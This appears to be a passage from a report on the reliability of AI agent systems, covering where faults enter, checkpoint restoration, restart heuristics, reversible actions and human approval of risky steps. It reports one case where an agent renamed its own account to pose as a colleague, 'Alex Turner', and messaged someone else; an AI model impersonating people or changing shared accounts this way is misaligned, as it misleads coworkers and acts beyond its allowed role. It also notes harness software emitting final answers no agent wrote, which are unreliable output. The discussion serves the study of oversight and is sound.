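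The finding that faults enter early has some outside support. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those cases. Where the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that led to the labelled mistake. Checking the plan before work starts might therefore prevent more trouble than checking the finished report, and reviewers would have much less to read.

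### Undoing mistakes

After a check finds an error, the system has to return to a sound state. One way is to restore a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's files and memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that going back to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have started again with the same fault.

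Agents had the same difficulty recovering on their own. They responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. A system that goes back to a checkpoint should therefore also tell the agent what the check found, or the agent may repeat the mistake.

The system also needs a way to notice that an agent has gone off course. Khanal and colleagues propose restarting with a fresh context when the agent's choice of tools becomes too disorderly. They measure disorder over five tool calls at a time, and an agent can reach their threshold only if those calls include at least four different tools. This rule would never restart an agent that keeps calling the same tool, but it might restart one that is sensibly using many. DeepSeek V3 reached the threshold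 in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, although it was one of the best models on those tasks. They haven't tested whether restarting would help. To catch loops, their software used a much simpler rule, ending a run when the same call appeared three times in six steps.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint does not undo its actions in the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back or recalled the message.

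Restarting can cause new damage. If an agent pays a bill and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request an identifier, so the bank can ignore a repeat. An agent writes a new request each time, which may not match the old one. A safer system would keep a record of payments outside the agent's memory and check it before sending any money.

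The best protection is to make actions reversible. An agent can work on a copy of a database, move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or save emails as drafts. A person can then approve the few actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them irreversible, and a person needs two minutes to review each action. Reviewing the ten takes 20 minutes. Reviewing all 1,000 would take over 33 hours, and most people would soon stop reading.

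Approval works only if the reviewer can see what is wrong. A request to pay a supplier £4,000 looks reasonable even if the agent has misread an invoice for £400, so the reviewer needs to see the invoice too. Wang and colleagues judged that human review could have addressed a third of the failures, but that another safeguard would have addressed each of them more directly. This judgement may understate the value of review for dangerous actions, because in 92 of the 95 runs the agents did nothing that affected a shared or outside system. Their evidence therefore can't show how well any of these safeguards would stop an agent from deleting a database or making a wrong payment.

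The software around the agents can also fail. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Von Neumann's point about the last component applies here, since better agents would not have made those answers more reliable.

### Work without a good checker

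These methods work best when someone can say in advance what a correct result looks like. For example, agents can convert records from one format to another, match payments to invoices, fix software that has thorough tests, or check quotations against their sources. Even if each agent makes a mistake once in 100 steps, the system can catch most of them and repeat the work. How much of this work is worth doing depends on the cost of checking it.

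In many jobs, a system can check only part of the work automatically. For example, it can check all 300 figures in a report on a company that a client wants to buy, but not whether the client should buy it. The automatic checks still help, because the person reviewing the report can concentrate on that difficult judgment without having to verify the figures too.

Business strategy, original research and much personal advice lack the conditions these methods depend on. Voting would select the model's most frequent opinion, which may just be its bias. Nobody can list the steps in advance or write a test for the result. A checkpoint is little use if a mistake takes two years to show. The agents that worked on the questions from two unpublished papers could tell from their tools whether their code ran, but not whether they had answered the questions.
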